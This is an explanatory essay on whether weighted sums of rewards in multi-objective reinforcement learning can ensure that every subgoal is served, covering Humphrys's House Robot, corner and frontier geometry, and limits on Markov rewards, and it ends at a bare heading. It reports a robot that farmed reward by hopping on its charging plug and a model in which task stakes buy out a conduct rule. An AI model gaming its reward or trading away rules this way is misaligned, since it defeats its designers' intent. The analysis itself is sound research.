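# Can a weighted sum of rewards make a system attend to every one of its goals?

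## The question and the terms needed to state it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each action. Many systems have several things to do at once, here called subgoals, each with its own reward. The common way to handle them is to multiply each reward by a fixed weight, add up the results and have the program maximise the total. This total is called a weighted sum, a linear combination or a linear scalarisation.

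In his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1997) argued that neither the plain sum of the rewards nor any weighted sum of them can "fully express the behavior of the whole creature that we want". The highest total may come from a solution that drops a subgoal, meaning that the system never serves it, or never serves it again after some point. A designer who wanted every subgoal looked after would count that as a failure. Humphrys wants a good total and also the assurance that "all subgoals are at some time attended to".

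The thesis makes the case in about a page of prose, without a proof, and its wording varies between "cannot" and "difficult". It makes a narrow claim about weighted sums of the subgoals' rewards and a broader claim that the demand is hard to express in reinforcement learning at all. Someone could accept the narrow claim and reject the broader one. The broader claim conflicts with a view that *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) attributes to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that maximising the expected total of a single number captures everything people mean by goals and purposes.

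Weighted sums remain the normal practice. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent methods for handling several objectives reduce to a weighted sum when implemented, including some formulated as constrained optimisation. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the same worry about present-day AI, that a sum lets a gain in helpfulness or user satisfaction make up for a violation of safety, legality or privacy.

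### The House Robot

Humphrys was thinking of a simulated household robot inspired by the family dog. It moves about a grid of 15 by 15 squares with three entrances and two inner walls, whose positions change every 700 steps. People cross the grid at random and leave dirt. The robot picks up the dirt, but it can carry only ten pieces before it has to return to its base, where it also recharges. At each step there is a 1 in 70 chance that a fire starts, and fires spread. The robot puts out the fire on a square by moving onto it. It should also keep out of the way of family members and follow strangers, but it has to come close to a person to tell which they are.

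None of these jobs is ever finished. There is always more dirt, and attending to a stranger on one side of the house may mean letting a fire grow on the other.

Humphrys wrote a points system to judge a whole robot. The robot earns 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for arriving at the base. It loses 1 point for getting in the way of family. It also loses 0.1 for each step with an unseen stranger in the house and 0.1 for each step with a fire burning, with a further 0.5 for a large fire. This is a weighted sum, in which putting out one fire is worth as much as arriving at the base fifty times.

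An earlier version gave the robot a full point for arriving at its charging plug. In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds new candidates from the best of the previous ones, to look for robots with high scores. It found one that jumped in and out of the plug non-stop, collecting a point every second step. The robot did not ignore fire completely, because a large fire loses it 1.2 points every two steps, more than it gains from the plug. It had no such reason to attend to dirt, since there was no penalty for leaving dirt on the floor. Humphrys cut the reward for the plug to 0.1.

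He used the repaired points total to rank his own methods for choosing between subgoals, then argued that the total does not completely define what he wanted, which he admitted was awkward. He defended the ranking by saying that those methods scored well precisely because they picked up rewards from all the subgoals. Still, he thought a definitive test would need an explicit penalty for solutions that ignore some subgoals.

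### From states to weighted sums

At each step the program observes a state, which is its information about the situation. The House Robot's state is a list of eight numbers, such as the direction of the nearest dirt and whether the bag is full, and there are 1.2 million possible states. The program then takes an action, which for the House Robot is moving in one of eight directions or staying still. The state changes, possibly partly by chance, and the program receives its rewards.

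A policy is the rule the program uses to choose its next action. It may fix one action for each state or draw the action at random with set probabilities. It may also have memory. For example, a program that always observes the same state must remember its last action to alternate between two actions.

The rewards in this standard picture are Markov rewards, meaning they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Humphrys's broad claim rests on this restriction. If the robot last followed a stranger a thousand steps ago, a Markov reward cannot depend on that unless the state records it.

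The return is what the rewards amount to over time. Because the program may run for ever, a plain total can grow without limit, and there are two usual ways round that. One is to multiply each reward by a number γ below 1, the discount factor, for every step it lies in the future:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Humphrys set the discount factor γ to 0.6, so a reward ten steps away counted for about 0.6 per cent of the same reward now. Return can instead be calculated as the long-run average, which is the average reward per step over an endless run. When outcomes depend on chance, a policy's return usually means its expected value, the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

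With several subgoals there are several returns, R₁, R₂ and so on, and the weighted sum is w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …. In *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The *Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* interprets each weight as the relative importance of its objective. Weighting the rewards at every step gives the same total as weighting the returns at the end, since the same terms are added. As a result, with fixed weights the problem is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states. This is a large practical advantage, because any algorithm for one reward will work unchanged. The drawback is that two quite different divisions of effort between the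 subgoals can produce the same total.

### A machine with three jobs

The House Robot is too complicated to solve by hand, so this section uses a simpler example that keeps the competition between subgoals and very little else. A machine does exactly one of three jobs at each step. A step on job 1 earns a reward of 5 for subgoal 1, a step on job 2 earns 3 for subgoal 2, and a step on job 3 earns 1 for subgoal 3. Each step earns nothing for the other two subgoals. The machine can choose any job at any step, and its choice doesn't change what it can do later, so it has only one state.

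Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the shares of its steps that the machine spends on each job in the long run. They add up to 1, and the three returns, as long-run averages, are

R₁ = 5p₁, R₂ = 3p₂, R₃ = p₃.

A machine that rotates through the jobs, one step each, has p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 1/3 and returns of 5/3, 1 and 1/3. A machine that never leaves job 1 has returns of 5, 0 and 0. The plain sum is 3 for the rotating machine and 5 for the one that neglects jobs 2 and 3, which is a simple example of Humphrys's complaint.

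The machine's state never changes, so a policy with neither memory nor randomness can only do the same job for ever. To divide its time between jobs, the machine needs a counter or a random draw. The jobs also require different amounts of work for the same return. A return of 0.1 per step takes one step in ten on job 3 but only one in fifty on job 1.

### Five meanings of "attended to"

Humphrys's phrase is looser than it looks. Here are five requirements that a designer might have in mind:

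- At least once: the system serves each subgoal at some point.
- Infinitely often: after each time the system serves a subgoal, it sooner or later serves it again.
- Limited gap: the number of steps between one service of a subgoal and the next never exceeds a stated limit.
- Expected level: each subgoal's long-run average reward reaches a stated amount in expectation.
- Level on every run: that average reaches the stated amount on each single run of the system.

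Whether a weighted sum is good enough depends on which of these meanings is intended, because a schedule can satisfy one without satisfying another. Suppose the machine tosses a fair coin before it starts. On heads, it rotates through the three jobs forever. On tails, it does job 3 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and alternates between jobs 1 and 2 at all other steps.

The machine does job 3 infinitely often whether the coin lands heads or tails. On tails, it does the job only ten times in the first thousand steps and twenty times in the first million. The gaps between repeats grow without limit, and the job's long-run share is zero. Its expected return is half of 1/3 plus half of 0, which is 1/6. If the designer asked for a level of 0.1 and a gap of at most ten steps, the schedule would meet the level in expectation but not on every run, and it would fail the gap limit.

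Small changes to the schedule give different patterns. The table shows the results for job 3, with the same limit and level.

| Schedule | At least once | Infinitely often | Limited gap | Expected level | Level on every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coin toss: rotation, or job 3 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 … | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Coin toss: rotation, or job 3 never | no | no | no | yes | no |
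| Job 3 once, then never again | yes | no | no | no | no |
| One step of each job, then two of each, then three … | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The limited gap is the most demanding requirement. A machine that does job 3 at least once in every ten steps earns at least 0.1 per step from it on every run, so a limited gap guarantees the levels. Meeting the levels does not guarantee a limited gap. In the last row, the machine works in longer and longer blocks, so the wait for job 3 grows without limit, yet each job still gets a third of the steps. The three average returns are the same as under plain rotation, so any score computed from them, whether a weighted sum or any other function, is the same for both schedules.

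Computer scientists who verify that systems meet their specifications know this difference. They often write the specifications in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. According to *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019), formulas in that language cannot limit how long a required event takes to happen, so an extension called Prompt-LTL adds an operator that can. In *Fairness and promptness in Muller formulas* (2022), Tible, Oualhadj and Varacca point out that an event may occur infinitely often "but with a vanishing frequency", which in practice guarantees nothing. The tails half of the coin-toss schedule is an example. Their paper also covers systems that break a rule during an initial phase and keep it from then on, which is reasonable for a machine that needs time to start up.

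"Every run" also needs a qualification. Suppose the machine picks one of the three jobs at random at each step, with equal chances. Job 3 might never come up, but the probability of that is zero, and most designers would ignore it. With probability 1, job 3 comes up infinitely often and takes a third of the steps. The limited gap still fails even if we ignore that case. After any step on job 3, the chance that the next ten steps all go to other jobs is (2/3)¹⁰, about 1.7 per cent, so overlong gaps are certain to occur sooner or later. Tible and colleagues prove more generally that, for a class of Prompt-LTL formulas, if almost all runs satisfy the formula, then every run does.

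Researchers have studied the distinction between an expected level and a level reached on every run. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a file-hosting service on which a user has a 20 per cent chance of a connection at 2,000 kB per second and an 80 per cent chance of one at 20 kB per second. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, which is a sensible figure for the administrator but of little use to a single user, who will almost certainly never see that speed and would rather know the chance of a fast connection. Similarly, a manufacturer with thousands of household robots may care about the expected level of fire-fighting, while a family with only one robot may care more about the level on each run.

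The choice also affects the kind of policy needed. For expected levels, Brázdil and colleagues show that a policy may need both randomness and memory, though finite memory is always enough. For levels on individual runs, hitting a target exactly can take infinite memory, but a memoryless random policy can get arbitrarily close. A designer can also combine the two kinds of demand. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) studies policies that maximise the expected averages while keeping the averages above a threshold with a stated probability.

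Taken literally, Humphrys's phrase "at some time" requires only that each subgoal be served at least once. He almost certainly wanted more, because his robot's jobs never end and he describes systems with several goals as ones "among which attention must endlessly switch". The weakest requirement that fits is that each subgoal be served infinitely often, which is also the exact opposite of dropping a subgoal. A householder would presumably want a limit on how long the robot goes without attending to fires, but the thesis gives no limit and no level.

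Even for the three-job machine, the answer depends on how "attend to" is read. The machine could do job 1 at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it would alternate between jobs 2 and 3. It would then serve every subgoal infinitely often, and its long-run average total would still be 5, the same as if it always did job 1. Maximising the plain sum of long-run averages therefore permits this schedule but does not require it. It does rule out any stated level above zero for job 3, because giving job 3 any share of the steps in the long run brings the total below 5. With a discount factor in place of the long-run average, even a single step on job 3 lowers the total.

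## Why the best weighted sum can leave a subgoal unserved

A designer who finds the three-job machine spending all its time on job 1 will probably try raising the weights on the other two jobs. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the machine's long-run score per step is

5w₁p₁ + 3w₂p₂ + w₃p₃.

The shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ add up to 1, so this score is an average of the three products 5w₁, 3w₂ and w₃ and cannot exceed the largest of them. If one product is larger than the other two, the machine gets the highest score only by giving that job a share of 1.

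| Weights on jobs 1, 2 and 3 | 5w₁ | 3w₂ | w₃ | What gets the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 | job 1 only |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | job 2 only |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | job 3 only |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.20 | any mixture of jobs 1 and 2 |
| 3/23, 5/23, 15/23 | 15/23 | 15/23 | 15/23 | any policy at all |

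Raising a job's weight has no effect until the weight passes a threshold, when the machine switches entirely to that job. Suppose the designer keeps w₁ and w₂ at 1 and slowly raises w₃. At 4.99 the machine still gives job 3 no time, but by 5.01 it spends all its time on job 3.

A mixture of all three jobs can be optimal only when the three products are equal, which means weights in the proportion 1/5 to 1/3 to 1. But then every policy gets the same score, including doing job 2 for ever, so rotation is optimal but not required. Even a small change in the weights can break the tie. Rounding the weights in the last row to two decimal places gives 0.13, 0.22 and 0.65. The products are then 0.65, 0.66 and 0.65, and the machine goes back to doing only job 2. So the machine never has to do all three jobs to get the highest score, whatever the weights.

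The same is true with a discount factor, because any step on a job with a smaller product lowers the total.

### Why the answer lies at a corner

The same thing can happen in much larger systems, for a geometrical reason. We can treat a policy's returns as the coordinates of a point. For the three-job machine, these points form a flat triangle with corners at (5, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and rotation gives a point in the middle of it.

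Quatmann and Katoen (2020) prove in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* that the achievable expected returns always form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. The proof relies on choosing between policies at random. For example, a system can reach the point 30 per cent of the way from one policy's returns to another's by choosing a policy before it starts, the second with probability 0.3 and the first otherwise. The expected return for each subgoal is then 0.7 times the first policy's return plus 0.3 times the second's.

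They also show that this set has a finite number of corners. Fixed weights combine the rewards into one, and for a single reward of this kind, some policy that always takes the same action in a given state is among the best. Every corner of the set comes from one of these policies, and there are only finitely many of them. The three-job machine has three, while a system with the House Robot's 1.2 million states and nine actions has 9 to the power of 1.2 million.

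Any point that is not a corner is an average of corners, and its weighted sum is the same average of the corners' weighted sums, so it cannot score higher than the best corner. Geometrically, points with equal scores form a plane, and maximising the score means pushing that plane outwards until it is about to leave the set. The plane usually last touches the set at a single corner. If it instead touches along a whole edge or face, all the points there have the same score, as in the tie between the three jobs. Changing the weights tilts the plane, but the solution usually stays at the same corner until it jumps to another.

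If every corner leaves some subgoal unserved, then whatever the weights, at least one of the best policies also leaves a subgoal unserved. This happens in the three-job machine because it has only one state, so each corner uses one fixed action. With more states, a corner can serve every subgoal. For example, a robot that picks up dirt on its way to a fire can serve both subgoals with one fixed action per state.

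Weighted sums are a good way to explore what is possible. Quatmann and Katoen's algorithm first gives all the weight to each objective in turn. It then picks weights under which all points on a flat face of the shape found so far score equally, and checks whether anything lies beyond that face. On the three-job machine, the first three weightings would find the three corners. The fourth, 1/5 to 1/3 to 1, would make the corners tie and show that nothing lies further out. On a benchmark with two objectives and about ten million states, the algorithm needed 12 weightings. A designer who knows the corners can get any balance between them by mixing policies, but has to choose the balance separately because the weights do not determine it.

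### Dents in the frontier

The coin toss matters to this argument because, without randomness or extra memory, the achievable returns are separate points, and some good ones may not maximize the weighted sum under any choice of weights. But some designers will not accept a household robot that decides at random whether to fight fires, and many learning methods produce policies with one fixed action per state.

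Suppose the three-job machine remembers its last job, and each change of job reduces that step's reward by a tenth. It can now rotate through jobs 1, 2 and 3 with one fixed action per state. Rotation gives returns of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3 for the three subgoals. No other policy with one fixed action per state does as well on all three, so rotation is on the frontier, also called the Pareto front, where no subgoal can gain without another losing. Yet its weighted sum is 0.9 times the average of 5w₁, 3w₂ and w₃, which is always less than the largest of them. Under every weighting, doing some single job therefore beats rotation, this time even when the three values are tied, which means that rotation lies in a dent in the frontier.

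A machine that picks one job at random before it starts and does that job forever has expected returns of 5/3, 1 and 1/3, which are higher than rotation's on every subgoal. But in any single run, it never does two of the three jobs. A machine with memory can instead work on each job in blocks of 100 steps. It loses almost nothing to changeovers, but each job then goes undone for 200 steps between turns.

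Dents also appear in experiments. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) tested weighted sums on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine looks for treasure. The more valuable treasures are further away, and the submarine loses a point for each step. Shah and Jeewa used a version whose frontier has ten points and bends inwards. They tried 11 weightings, from all the weight on time to all on treasure in increments of 0.1. They trained the program for 400,000 steps on each weighting and averaged the results over ten trials.

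The weighted sum found two of the ten points, the nearest treasure and the most distant one. Chebyshev scalarisation, which scores an action by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated options instead of reducing them to one number, found nine. The weighted sum's two points are the ones expected from the geometry, and a finer choice of weights would not have found the others. Pareto Q-learning missed its one point for a different reason, since it can find points in dents.

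The solution that the weighted sum missed brings a discounted treasure value of 6.78 with a discounted time penalty of 7.46. A lottery that sends the submarine to the most distant treasure about a third of the time, and to the nearest one otherwise, brings the same expected treasure value with a time penalty of only about 3.5. The lottery is better for someone who cares only about averages, but someone who needs a medium-sized treasure on every trip will never get it from a weighted sum.

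The weighted sum missed eight solutions out of ten, but this loss barely affects the hypervolume, a common measure of success. The hypervolume is the area or volume that a set of solutions covers from a reference point. It was 777.66 for the weighted sum and 801.84 for the true frontier, so the weighted sum achieved 97 per cent of the possible hypervolume.

Weighted sums are not always the worse choice in practice. In Shah and Jeewa's other experiment, Four-Room, a program collects shapes of three kinds on its way to a goal. With 64 weightings, the weighted sum found 12 solutions and the Chebyshev rule 9 according to the paper's table, or 14 and 11 according to its text. The weighted sum's solutions mostly concentrated on collecting red circles. Pareto Q-learning could not handle a problem of that size. The true frontier is unknown, so it is unclear whether any missing solutions lay in dents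 or the learning algorithm failed to find or keep them.

### Two goals in one run

Long-run averages are not the only place where a sum goes wrong. Suppose a system runs once, has two goals, and can choose between two options:

- Option A achieves both goals with probability 0.4 and otherwise neither.
- Option B achieves exactly one goal, and a fair coin decides which.

Under option A, each of two goals has a 0.4 chance of success, and under option B, each has a 0.5 chance. If the first goal has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, option A scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 and option B scores 0.5w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5. Option B therefore scores higher for every w, even though it never achieves both goals.

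This failure comes from scoring the options by their expected returns, not from corners or dents. Option B has the higher expected return on both goals, so any score that rises with the two returns will favor it. Even a score based only on the worse-served goal would favor B, by 0.5 to 0.4. The two returns measure how often each goal succeeds but not whether the goals succeed together, so no calculation from the returns alone can recover that information.

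*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. Its algorithm trains a team of programs to maximise a weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting several specifications in linear temporal logic. The example has two specifications, each requiring that some event eventually happen, which is the "at least once" reading of being attended to. Whatever the weights, the policy that maximises the weighted sum takes a different action from the policy most likely to make both events happen.

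The researchers do not see this as a defect in weighted sums. They think that which of the two policies is more natural depends on the goals and the setting, and that allowing weights as well as logical combinations lets a designer express more than logic alone would. In their framework, "both events happen eventually" is itself a specification, so a designer who wants both events can add it as a third goal with its own weight. In the coin example, three equal weights give option A a score of 0.4 and option B a score of 1/3, so A now has the higher weighted sum. However, the system then needs memory to keep track of which goals it has already achieved, and the designer has to know in advance that the combination matters.

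### The robot at the charging plug

Humphrys ran into the problem by accident, with the early points system that favoured jumping in and out of the charging plug. The best robot under that system scored 29.590 points per 100 steps. Jumping continuously would have earned 50 points from the plug alone, so the robot presumably lost the rest to fires, other penalties and time spent finding the plug.

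Humphrys, in *The House Robot problem*, explains why the size of such a reward matters. A program with a single job and two possible rewards, one for success and a smaller one for everything else, learns the same policy whatever the two numbers are. With three or more different rewards, their relative sizes change the policy, and the result of maximising them becomes hard to predict. He calls reward functions the "black art" of reinforcement learning.

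With the plug's reward cut to 0.1, non-stop jumping earns at most 5 points per 100 steps. Under the new scoring, an ordinary learning program scored 6.285, and a hand-written program with strict priorities (fire first, then people, then dirt) scored 8.612. A program that learned when to switch between five specialised learners scored 13.641. Humphrys took this as evidence that the best behaviour interleaves goals instead of ranking them.

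Changing a weight moved the best robot to a different kind of behaviour, as the geometry would suggest, and the new behaviour was much closer to what Humphrys wanted. This counts in favour of weighted sums, because careful tuning can produce a score that rewards attention to several subgoals. But the tuning came after someone had watched the robot fail. Humphrys never found the best possible policy under the repaired score, so nobody knows whether it would have served every subgoal.

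### A rule that a large enough reward can buy out

With fixed weights, the three-job machine's choice of job also depends on the reward for each job. At equal weights, a machine doing job 1 would switch to job 3 if the reward for job 3 rose above 5. This dependence matters more when one subgoal is a rule of conduct that the system should follow however valuable its task becomes. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this case in a model of selection among copies of an AI agent.

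In each generation, all copies face the same situation and choose between completing a task and observing a rule. Humans then reward one of the two actions. Copies that took the rewarded action produce a fixed number of new copies, and the others produce none. The model rests on three assumptions:

- Situations and rewarded actions are independent from one generation to the next, with fixed probabilities, and do not depend on what the copies do.
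- The rewarded action is the same for every copy.
- There are so many copies that a policy's probabilities are exact shares of the population.

Under these assumptions, the population grows fastest in the long run if it takes each action as often as humans reward it. If humans never reward the task, the best policy never does it.

A fixed linear policy has two weights, θ_T for the task and θ_C for conduct, neither of them negative. Each situation has task stakes u_T and conduct stakes u_C, both positive, which measure how strongly each objective favours its own action. The policy chooses the task with probability

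σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Proposition 3 of the paper has four parts:

1. If θ_T is above zero, the probability of choosing the task rises with the task stakes and approaches 1, however high the conduct stakes are.
2. If θ_T is zero, the policy never chooses the task more than half the time. It loses growth wherever humans reward the task more often than that.
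3. Suppose there are two situations in which humans sometimes reward each action and whose stakes are not in proportion. Then exactly one pair of weights loses the least growth. It still loses some if there is any situation in which humans never reward the task.
4. Under the same condition, take the best policy with θ_T = 0. For each situation, subtract how often that policy chooses the task from how often humans reward it, multiply by the task stakes and by how common the situation is, and add up the results. The best weights have θ_T above zero exactly when this total is positive. Each situation then has a price, θ_C u_C/θ_T, and the policy breaks the rule more often than not once the task stakes exceed it.

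Brennan and colleagues illustrate this with 144 equally likely situations, in which the task stakes and conduct stakes each range from 0.25 to 3. In the 60 situations where the conduct stakes are 2 or more, humans never reward the task. The best weights are 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for conduct. With these weights, the policy does the forbidden task about 64 per cent of the time when the conduct stakes are 2 and the task stakes are 3. The lost growth makes the population about 7 per cent smaller in each generation than it could have been.

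This result differs from the corner argument. A fixed linear policy chooses at random, with odds that depend on the weighted score, so with finite weights it never drops either action completely. A policy that always took the action with the higher weighted score would be closer to the three-job machine. The paper shows that such a policy eventually wipes out its population wherever humans sometimes reward each action. The first part of the proposition is simple arithmetic, but the claims about lost growth depend on the model of selection, especially the assumption that every copy faces the same rewarded action. In ordinary weighted sums too, a finite weight on a rule means that enough reward from other goals can outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

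### When a sum does no harm

Subgoals do not conflict if one policy gives each of them its highest possible return. Hammond and colleagues define a similar condition for players: in a common-interest game, a single joint policy is best for every player from every state. A policy that is best for every subgoal maximises the weighted sum for any non-negative weights. If all the weights are above zero, every other policy that maximises the sum must also give each subgoal its highest return, because a shortfall on one could not be made up on another. For example, a machine that could do three jobs at the same time would do all of them under any positive weights. If job 3 had a weight of zero, the sum would not reward the machine for doing it.

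A sum can also work when the reward for a subgoal runs out as the system serves it. The House Robot can't put out the same fire twice, and a full bag stops it collecting dirt until it visits its base. People dropped a new piece of dirt every three steps, but Humphrys never let more than five pieces lie on the floor at once. The plug was different because its reward never ran out.

The three-job machine can serve all three subgoals when work is limited. Suppose there is only enough of job 1 to fill half its steps, and enough of job 2 to fill three steps in ten. To maximise the plain sum, the machine does all the available work on jobs 1 and 2 and spends the remaining fifth of its time on job 3. Its returns are 2.5, 0.9 and 0.2, for a total of 3.6. The best policy is still at a corner, but of a different shape, because the limits on work have cut off part of the triangle. A system can also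 return to a neglected subgoal if a job pays more the longer it has waited.

How well this works depends on how much there is to do. If job 1 could fill 60 per cent of the machine's time and job 2 could fill 50 per cent, the machine would spend 60 per cent of its time on job 1, the remaining 40 per cent on job 2 and none on job 3.

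## What any single reward function can and cannot express

A designer who has given up on weights can still throw out the rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and write a new reward function. Humphrys's broad claim, that the demand is hard to express in reinforcement learning at all, covers that attempt too. It helps to separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Weighted sums: no weighted sum of the given rewards makes a system attend to every subgoal.
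- Markov rewards: no Markov reward on the original state does so.
- Rewards with memory: no reward does so even on an enlarged state, which is the state with memory added.

Suppose the designer wants the three-job machine to spend 80 per cent of its steps on job 1 and 10 per cent on each of the others, which gives returns of 4, 0.3 and 0.1. No weighted sum of the returns can make the machine keep to that split. The split gets the highest weighted sum only when all three jobs tie, and then the machine scores just as well by doing one job and neglecting the other two.

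The claim about Markov rewards is also true. The machine has only one state, so a Markov reward is three numbers a, b and c, one for each job. Any three numbers are a weighted sum of the original rewards, with weights a/5, b/3 and c. With one state, then, this claim is the same as the claim about weighted sums. In a larger system the two claims differ, because a new reward can vary from state to state in ways that no weighting of the old rewards can match.

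Skalse and Abate (2024) give the general rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Under a Markov reward, each state has a set of best actions, and the optimal policies are exactly those that choose only from these sets. So if a random mixture of actions is optimal, each action in it is also optimal alone. For example, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

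The claim about rewards with memory is false for this target. Suppose the machine has a counter that runs from 1 to 10 and then restarts. It gets a reward of 0 for doing job 1 at counts 1 to 8, job 2 at count 9 and job 3 at count 10, and a reward of −1 for anything else. With a discount factor, this schedule is the only optimal policy, because every departure from it earns a reward of −1. The schedule also serves each job at least once in every ten steps, so it meets a ten-step limit on the gap.

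The designer has written the behaviour into the reward, which leaves the machine nothing to work out. A less rigid version keeps the original rewards and adds a record of how long jobs 2 and 3 have waited. At each step, the machine loses 1 point for each of these jobs that it has not done in the last ten steps. Neglecting job 3 would gain it 4 points every ten steps, or 0.4 per step, which is less than the penalty of 1 point per step. In the long run, the machine does best by doing jobs 2 and 3 once each every ten steps and job 1 the rest of the time. The shares are again 80, 10 and 10 percent, but the designer specified only how long jobs 2 and 3 may wait without a penalty.

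### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied three ways to define a task in a system with a finite number of states: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs of a fixed length. The policies take one fixed action in each state, and the rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One such task is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

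Another of their examples is closer to the problem of neglected subgoals. In household terms, a robot alternates between two rooms and can do either of two jobs in each. The designer wants both jobs done and doesn't mind which job it does in which room. If a reward function makes both arrangements optimal, it makes both jobs optimal in both rooms, so doing the same job in both rooms is optimal too.

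Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which the acceptable policies can earn different totals as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This doesn't help the two-room robot. The two good arrangements together earn the same four rewards as the two bad ones, so their combined totals are equal and the good arrangements can't both beat both bad ones.

Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward cannot. Miura, in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), proves that for any set of policies with one fixed action per state, there is a set of Markov rewards that characterises it. For the two-room robot, one reward for each job and a minimum level for each reward are enough.

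A designer can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues to find a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each one visits each state. It does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, then searches for a reward that ranks the acceptable policies above these others. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

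They ran the algorithm on 200 random tasks per setting, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. They caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose, but this one is consistent with the two-room example.

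They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who writes the desired behaviour into the reward therefore needs to know where the system will operate. That is a serious restriction for something like the House Robot, whose inner walls keep moving.

### The best policy and the whole ranking

So far the test has been whether a reward ranks the right policies highest. Skalse and Abate point out that this is trivial for a single policy with one fixed action per state, since a reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other always works. They use a stricter test, in which the reward must put all policies in the right order, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy. The reward therefore also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does produce.

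In the ten-step schedule, a machine that always does job 1 makes two mistakes in every ten steps. A machine that follows the schedule one step late makes three, at counts 1, 9 and 10. The first machine therefore earns more reward than the second, even though it neglects jobs 2 and 3 completely and the second gives every job exactly its intended share. If training stopped short of the best policy, it could easily produce a machine that neglects some of its jobs.

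Skalse and Abate consider rankings that depend only on the subgoals' discounted returns. They prove that, under the stricter test, if no weighted sum of the subgoals' rewards reproduces such a ranking, then no other Markov reward on the same states with the same discount factor can reproduce it either.

The proof describes each policy by a list of numbers, one for each combination of state and action, showing how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions discounted. The policy's return under any Markov reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for its state and action, so it is a linear function of the list. If the new return depends only on the subgoals' returns, it stays constant whenever they all do. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the subgoals' returns, possibly plus a constant.

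The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. In Skalse and Abate's version, subgoals replace people and returns replace utilities. Harsanyi's theorem does not cover their version, because a learning system has infinitely many possible runs and its policies can generate only some of the lotteries over those runs.

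Harsanyi's conditions allow negative weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, defends this by arguing that a group might want to count a sociopath's preference for an option against that option. All the weights are positive under a stronger condition, which requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever some members do and none disagrees.

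Skalse and Abate apply their theorem to four common rules for ranking policies. A Markov reward can match these rules only in special cases.

| Rule for ranking policies | When a Markov reward can match it |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic order: compare the first subgoal's return, and use the next one only to break ties | Every subgoal's reward ranks the policies in the same order, in exactly the reverse order, or all equally |
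| Compare the lowest of the returns | The same subgoal has the lowest return under every policy |
| Count how many subgoals reach a minimum level | No level separates the policies: all reach it or none does |
| Maximise one return, with a minimum level for another | The two rewards rank policies in the same order, no policy exceeds the minimum, or none falls below it |

Whether a weighted sum can express a lexicographic order depends on whether it must match only the best policy or the whole ranking. If the three-job machine puts job 1 first, then job 2, then job 3, the best policy is to do job 1 forever. The plain sum has the same best policy, and both drop the other two subgoals. But no weighted sum gives the whole ranking. It would have to rank doing only job 2 above doing only job 3, so 3w₂ must be larger than w₃. It would also have to rank doing job 1 very rarely, and job 3 the rest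 of the time, above doing only job 2. However large w₁ is, the second condition fails once job 1 becomes rare enough. If the order only has to cover a finite list of policies, large enough weights on the higher-priority jobs can reproduce it.

Another idea is to build in diminishing returns, so that each addition to a subgoal's total counts for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward cannot do this either. With a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Applying diminishing returns to a whole run's total requires memory of what the system has already earned.

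### Axioms for a single reward

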